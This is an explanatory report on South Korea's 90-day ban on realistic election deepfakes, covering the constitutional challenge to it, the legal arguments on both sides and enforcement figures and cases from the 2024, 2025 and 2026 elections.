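Open Net Korea's *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025) describes the complaint that the online free speech group filed with the Constitutional Court on 1 October 2025. The group mainly objects that the ban treats all realistic campaign deepfakes alike, regardless of whether the content is true, the person shown agreed to it or it carries a label. Its examples include satire, a video explaining a candidate's policies, a re-creation of a proven event after someone destroyed the evidence, and a clip altered only to improve the weather. Open Net also objects to singling out one technology, because people have always used new tools to express themselves more vividly.

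Lasse Schuldt, a legal scholar, makes a similar criticism in Verfassungsblog's *Every Fake You Make* (2024). Earlier laws against false news in Southeast Asia mostly required proof that a falsehood was likely to cause harm, whereas the Korean ban presumes harm in every case. A reader replied that a deepfake by its nature makes it seem that something happened when it did not, and asked why anyone would need to fake a real event. One possible reason is that footage of the event is missing, as in Open Net's example.

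Supporters of the ban have a good argument that a candidate's consent is not enough, because an avatar that is warmer or more fluent than the real politician may still mislead voters. They can also argue that AI deserves special treatment. Prime Minister Kim Min-seok said in April 2026 that AI can make scenes that never happened look real and that social media spreads them faster, which damages trust in elections as well as in particular candidates. Fakes can also give politicians an excuse to dismiss genuine recordings of their own mistakes.

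Their reply on labels is weaker. Labels can disappear when people crop and repost a clip, as President Lee suggested in his question, and there is less time to correct the record just before a vote. In Slovakia, a fake recording of a candidate discussing election rigging spread days before the election. But this argument supports a ban of a week or two much better than one of three months. Parliament accepts labeled deepfakes until 90 days before an election, and it is hard to see why labels would stop working then.

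Open Net also says that the ban prevents voters who fear retaliation from campaigning through a realistic invented persona. The Constitutional Court has protected anonymous political speech before. In *공직선거법 제82조의6 제1항 등 위헌확인 등* (2021), it struck down a rule that made online news sites verify the names of people who posted support for or opposition to candidates during campaigns. This is probably Open Net's weakest example, though, because a voter can stay anonymous by writing a post or using an obvious cartoon.

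### Would the older law be enough?

Open Net argues that the offence of publishing false statements already deals with harmful deepfakes, and points out that the NEC said before the ban that the offence could cover them. A later complaint gives this argument some support. *Deepfakes, real votes* reports that on 9 February 2026 the NEC made its first complaint to the police since the new rules, over false information spread with deepfake technology before the June local elections. The complaint came before the 90-day ban for those elections began on 5 March.

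The case for a separate ban is that falsehood can be slow and difficult to prove, and prosecutors have only six months to bring charges for election crimes. Under the ban, they need to show that a clip is AI-made, realistic and meant for campaigning, but not whether the candidate ever said the words in it. Schuldt notes that nobody had been convicted under Singapore's 2019 law against online falsehoods by October 2024, and suggests this may be partly because probable harm is difficult to prove.

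He still thinks this convenience is dangerous, because he expects other governments to copy such bans, which would discourage harmless speech and make officials the judges of what is true. The first worry is reasonable, but the second fits the Korean ban poorly. An NEC official applying the ban has to decide whether a clip looks real, whereas the older offence, on which Open Net would rely, requires officials and courts to decide whether a political claim is true.

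### What the Constitutional Court might decide

The legal test favours Open Net, because the court has held that parliament must choose the least restrictive means when it limits political speech to keep elections fair, so that "freedom should be the rule and prohibition the exception". In July 2022 it struck down a ban on gatherings held during the campaign period to influence an election. Heo's *Constitutional Court Rules 'Public Official Election Act' Banning Assemblies During Election Period* reports that the majority found an abstract risk to fairness could hardly justify the ban, while the dissenters did not think the restriction excessive. In June 2024 the justices ruled six to three that part of the offence of defaming candidates was unconstitutional, according to Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Rules Unconstitutional the 'Person Seeking Candidacy' Clause*.

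The government could answer that Article 82-8 restricts people much less than a ban on attending gatherings does. Voters can still make the same political point in text, with genuine footage or in an obvious drawing, while someone barred from a gathering has no close substitute. This is a serious argument, but it does not explain why a label would not be enough for satire or a candidate's own avatar. The heavy penalties also make the ban harder to defend, since the minimum fine under the Act for breaking it is 10 million won.

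Singapore and the European Union have chosen narrower rules. Singapore's government introduced a similar ban in September 2024, although Open Net calls the Korean one unprecedented. Singapore's bill covers only realistic online election advertising that shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not, so an accurate re-creation would be legal. It applies from the formal calling of an election until the polls close, exempts private messages and authorised news outlets, and sets a maximum of 12 months in prison. The EU's AI Act relies on disclosure, with lighter duties for evident satire, and does not cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Min Seong-jae, a professor of communication, considers South Korea's approach stricter than those of the EU and the United States. In The Korea Times' *Deepfake regulations*, he warns that broad laws against false news may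 suppress parody and criticism, but he leaves open whether the Korean approach will work.

The Constitutional Court does not appear to have ruled on the complaint by early December 2026. Even if Open Net wins, some form of the ban may survive. In 2022 and 2023 the court found parts of two neighbouring articles, on campaign displays and printed material, incompatible with the constitution, and parliament rewrote them in August 2023. Parliament could also rewrite Article 82-8, for example by exempting labelled avatars and satire or shortening the 90-day period.

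## How has the election deepfake ban been enforced?

The National Election Commission (NEC) has enforced the deepfake rules mainly by asking for posts to be deleted. It made thousands of these requests in each of the last two national elections, while police sent a total of 29 people to prosecutors over election deepfakes. There is no known conviction under the 90-day ban itself.

### From a post to a verdict

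Most cases start with NEC staff searching social media. 김명훈 reported that in 2025 they checked suspicious posts by looking and listening for signs of manipulation, running the file through a detection program, and then consulting AI experts. If they decide a post is illegal, they request its deletion.

Most posts lead to no further action. The NEC can also send a warning, and it can issue an administrative fine for breaking the labelling rule, which applies outside the 90-day period. Breaking the 90-day ban is a crime, so the NEC cannot fine anyone for it and must either file a criminal complaint or ask the police to investigate. Police then decide whether to refer the suspect to prosecutors, prosecutors decide whether to indict, and a court decides on guilt and punishment.

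People outside the NEC can also complain to the police. OECD's *Politician Accused of Deepfake Misinformation in Election Campaign* (2025) describes a complaint that Democratic Party lawmakers filed a week before the NEC's first. They accused a People Power Party politician of spreading false information by posting an AI-made image of a judge dining with associates.

| | April 2024 general election | June 2025 presidential election | June 2026 local elections |
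|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal AI material | 388 items | 10,510 items | 8,832 items by 20 May |
| NEC criminal complaints | None | First one on 29 May, against three people | Two by 20 May |
| People police investigated | Not known | 26 | 87 |
| People police referred | Not known | 3 | 26 |

Ahn (2026), in *Over 10,000 ‘AI·deepfake illegal election materials’ proliferated during the presidential election*, reports the first two totals for illegal material from the interior ministry, which describes them as items detected online. The 2026 figure, from *Deepfakes, real votes*, is a count of deletion requests, but that article compares it directly with the 2025 total, so the numbers probably belong to the same series. A deletion request does not prove that the post was removed or that a court would have found it illegal.

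NEC staff increasingly depend on software because they often cannot tell a good fake from real footage by eye. The ministry reported an accuracy of about 92% for a detection model it developed with the National Forensic Service for the 2026 elections. The model examines the whole video and also checks particular areas, such as faces, for traces of editing. At that accuracy, it would still wrongly flag many clips if most of those that staff check are real. For example, if 100 out of 1,000 clips were fake and the model were equally accurate on fake and real footage, it would catch 92 fakes but also flag 72 real clips. Software also cannot determine whether someone posted a clip to campaign, or whether an ordinary voter would think it was real.

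### 2024: removals but no prosecutions

The law had been in force for only 72 days when South Koreans voted on 10 April 2024. The authorities found 388 illegal AI-made videos and images during that election, but nobody seems to have been prosecuted under the new article. The National Election Commission filed its first criminal complaint in 2025. In April of that year, Choi (2025) reported in *Deepfakes cast shadow over South Korea’s presidential election* that there had still been no indictments under the article. By then it was too late to charge anyone over the general election, because the six-month limit for election crimes had run out in October 2024.

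### 2025: a snap election and the first complaint

The ban covers the 90 days before election day. Yoon's removal from office on 4 April 2025 led to an election 60 days later, on 3 June, so the ban already applied when he was removed. Campaigners therefore had no time when they knew an election was coming and could still use a realistic deepfake with a label. The NEC's special teams started work on 9 April.

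The 10,510 illegal items were 27 times the 2024 total, although the special teams had only 55 days to find them. Better and cheaper tools must explain part of the increase. Choi wrote that anyone could make a realistic campaign deepfake in under two minutes with publicly available AI. A presidential race also attracts more attention than most parliamentary ones, and the NEC may have searched harder than in 2024. The totals don't show how much each of these causes contributed.

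The NEC filed its first criminal complaint on 29 May, five days before the vote. Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering* reports that the NEC accused three people, described as YouTube channel operators, of making and posting deepfakes to support or oppose candidates. The allegations included 35 posts on online community boards with images of candidates in prison uniform in jail cells. The material mainly concerned Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party and Kim Moon-soo of the People Power Party. The allegations also covered ten YouTube videos in which AI-made female newsreaders presented items meant to help or hurt particular candidates.

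The prison images are a borderline case under the ban, because a defendant could argue that they were obvious satire. A voter who knew that both men were out campaigning would hardly have believed they were in jail. The newsreader videos seem to fit the ban better, because viewers could easily mistake an AI presenter for a real one, whatever they knew about the candidates.

Police investigated 26 people over deepfakes in that election and referred three of them. The NEC's complaint also named three people, but they may not be the same three. Prosecutors had until 3 December 2025 to bring charges, and no verdict is known in any of these cases.

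### The first fines and the first candidate

The next two steps both came before 5 March 2026, when the 90-day period for the June local elections began, so the ban could not be the legal basis for either.

In December 2025, a local NEC office in North Gyeongsang Province fined two people 5 million won each (about $3,400) for breaking the labelling rule. These were the first fines under the deepfake law. MLex called them the law's first enforcement, but the NEC had already gone to the police in May.

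On 9 February 2026 the NEC complained to the police about a man seeking to become mayor of Nam District in Ulsan for the Democratic Party. He had posted a fake news report in which an AI-made anchor announced that TIME magazine had chosen him to lead the district. He withdrew two weeks later. This was the NEC's first complaint against a candidate, as OECD's *First Legal Action in South Korea Against Deepfake Election Misinformation* reports. *Deepfakes, real votes* incorrectly describes it as the NEC's first complaint since the deepfake rules were added.

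A court in Ulsan has since fined him 2 million won, according to Segye Ilbo's *타임 표지에 예비후보 얼굴 합성했다가* (2026), published on 3 December. He was convicted of the aggravated form of the older offence of publishing false statements. The fine was less than half of what each of the two people in North Gyeongsang had to pay for a missing label, although they were not criminally convicted. It would still have been enough for him to lose the office if he had won. 김 (2026), in *당선자만 138명…6·3지선 선거법 위반 혐의 1947명 ‘무더기 기소’*, explains that a winner loses the seat once a fine of 1 million won or more under the election law becomes final.

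### Removals before the 2026 vote

The NEC assigned 440 people to a special response team in December 2025. By 20 May, two weeks before the vote, it had requested 8,832 deletions and was adding hundreds a day. It needed only about 120 a day over the remaining two weeks to pass the 2025 total, so it very probably passed it.

The NEC rarely took measures stronger than deletion requests. It had issued 32 warnings, asked the police for one investigation and filed two complaints, or one such measure for about every 250 deletion requests. If the Ulsan case was one of the two complaints, the NEC filed only one in the first 11 weeks of the 90-day period.

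An image from May shows why deepfakes are often deleted late. Thousands of people had seen it by the time it emerged that it was AI-made. It showed a man from behind, carrying shopping through a traditional market in a Rebuilding Korea Party jacket, who looked like the party's leader, Cho Kuk, then running in a parliamentary by-election. Cho's campaign denied making it. An NEC official said staff also have trouble finding deepfakes in closed spaces such as group chats on the messaging app KakaoTalk, so the removal figures mostly cover public posts.

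The official said people often complain that the NEC is interfering with posts made out of "fan support". Some politicians also object, arguing that AI makes campaigning much cheaper and that officials cannot realistically police everything supporters make on their own initiative. Their complaint has some merit, because the NEC decides what to request, and so few cases reach a judge that courts have had almost no chance to rule on which of these thousands of posts broke the law.

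### Police and prosecution figures for 2026

Police announced their final results on 4 December, the day after the deadline for charges. 최 (2026), in *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가*, reports that police investigated 8,192 people for election offences of all kinds and referred 2,583 to prosecutors. Of those investigated, 87 (about 1%) were deepfake suspects, and 26 of them were referred. The referral rate was 30% in deepfake cases and 32% overall, so deepfake cases do not seem to have been much harder for police to refer than other election cases.

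The number of deepfake suspects more than tripled from 2025, and their referral rate rose from 12% to 30%. The rise in suspects does not mean that deepfakes tripled. Deletion requests would have had to grow by more than 1,600 a day in the last two weeks to reach three times the 2025 total. The 2026 elections were also the first in which police had sole responsibility for investigating election crimes, and they assigned 2,096 officers to special teams at 279 police offices. Local elections also involve far more candidates than a presidential election. There were only three referrals in 2025, so the change in the referral rate is weak evidence of a trend.

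The figure of 87 may also miss some cases. Police put 2,546 people in a category for false statements and similar attacks, which may include some people who spread false deepfakes but are not among the 87.

Most of this enforcement came too late to affect the campaign. 박 (2026) reports in *경찰, '6·3 지선' 선거사범 4191명 검거...가짜뉴스 유포 32.5%* that police had referred only 265 election suspects of all kinds by the end of election day, about a tenth of the final number. Prosecutions may deter people in the next election, but only quick removal can limit what voters see during the current campaign.

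Prosecutors had indicted 1,947 people for election offences by 3 December, according to 윤 (2026), in *6·3 지선 선거사범 1947명 기소...당선자 138명*. Of these, 515 were indicted for offences involving money, 254 for false or defamatory campaigning and 230 for violence. The other 948 fall into a mixed category that includes illegal campaigning, and the election law classes a breach of the 90-day ban as illegal campaigning. There is no separate figure for deepfakes, but the number of people indicted over them is probably no higher than 26, the number police referred.

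### The South Gyeongsang governor's race

The most prominent investigation concerned the re-election campaign of Park Wan-su, the People Power Party governor of South Gyeongsang Province. Late in the race, his campaign was accused of arranging, with help from provincial officials, deepfake videos attacking his Democratic Party opponent, Kim Kyoung-soo. Park won. On 9 June, six days after the vote, police searched the provincial government's offices and seized computers and hard disks, the regional broadcaster KNN reported in *지방선거 후폭풍...경남 당선인 대상 수사 본격화* (2026).

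In August police sought to detain three current or former officials and the head of a private company. Police alleged that the four had recruited someone to make deepfake videos and provided that person with lodging and wages, KNN reported. The Changwon District Court refused all four warrants on 28 August. It said investigators had already secured much of the evidence and the suspects needed to be able to defend themselves (주, 2026, *'박완수 캠프 딥페이크 의혹' 4명 영장 기각*).

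Police also looked into a complaint against the whistleblower and a journalist who had made the allegations public, and cleared both in September. The evidence the two had submitted included signs that officials had ordered the videos, and police concluded that they had no reason to think their claims were false, according to KNN. On 7 October police questioned Park as a suspect for 13 hours.

이 (2026), in *'선거법 위반' 박완수 지사 불송치...캠프 12명 송치*, reported on 27 November that police had found the deepfake ban did not apply because they did not consider the video hard to tell from reality. They did not refer Park to prosecutors, citing a lack of direct evidence, but they referred 12 other people on different election charges. Park said it was regrettable that the 12 faced charges.

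On 2 December, a day before the deadline, prosecutors indicted ten of the 12. Nine are accused of paying or receiving money for making promotional videos, and three of taking part in the campaign while they were public officials. Two people face both charges. These details come from 정 (2026), *박완수 도지사 캠프 관계자 등 10명 재판 넘겨져*. None of the ten has been tried yet.

The decision on the video is hard to reconcile with the NEC's view that even a slight possibility of confusion is enough for the ban to apply. Police may have applied a stricter test, or the video may have looked artificial. The six-month investigation into an alleged deepfake ended in charges that prosecutors could also have brought over a video filmed with actors.

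### Did deepfakes affect voters?

There is no good evidence that deepfakes changed the result of any of these three elections, or that removing them kept them from doing so. Reports mostly give view counts, which don't show whether a video changed anyone's vote. Choi describes a video from before the 2025 election, viewed nearly 1.4 million times, in which Yoon appears to pull a wig off Han Dong-hoon, a leading politician in Yoon's party. Many viewers were probably laughing at it, and some may have watched it several times.

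Bae Sang-hoon, a professor of police administration, told Choi that sensational material can leave a lasting impression even when it has no basis in fact, especially on voters without strong party loyalties. His warning is plausible, but testing it would require surveys of what voters saw and believed, and records of how many people viewed each illegal post before it came down.
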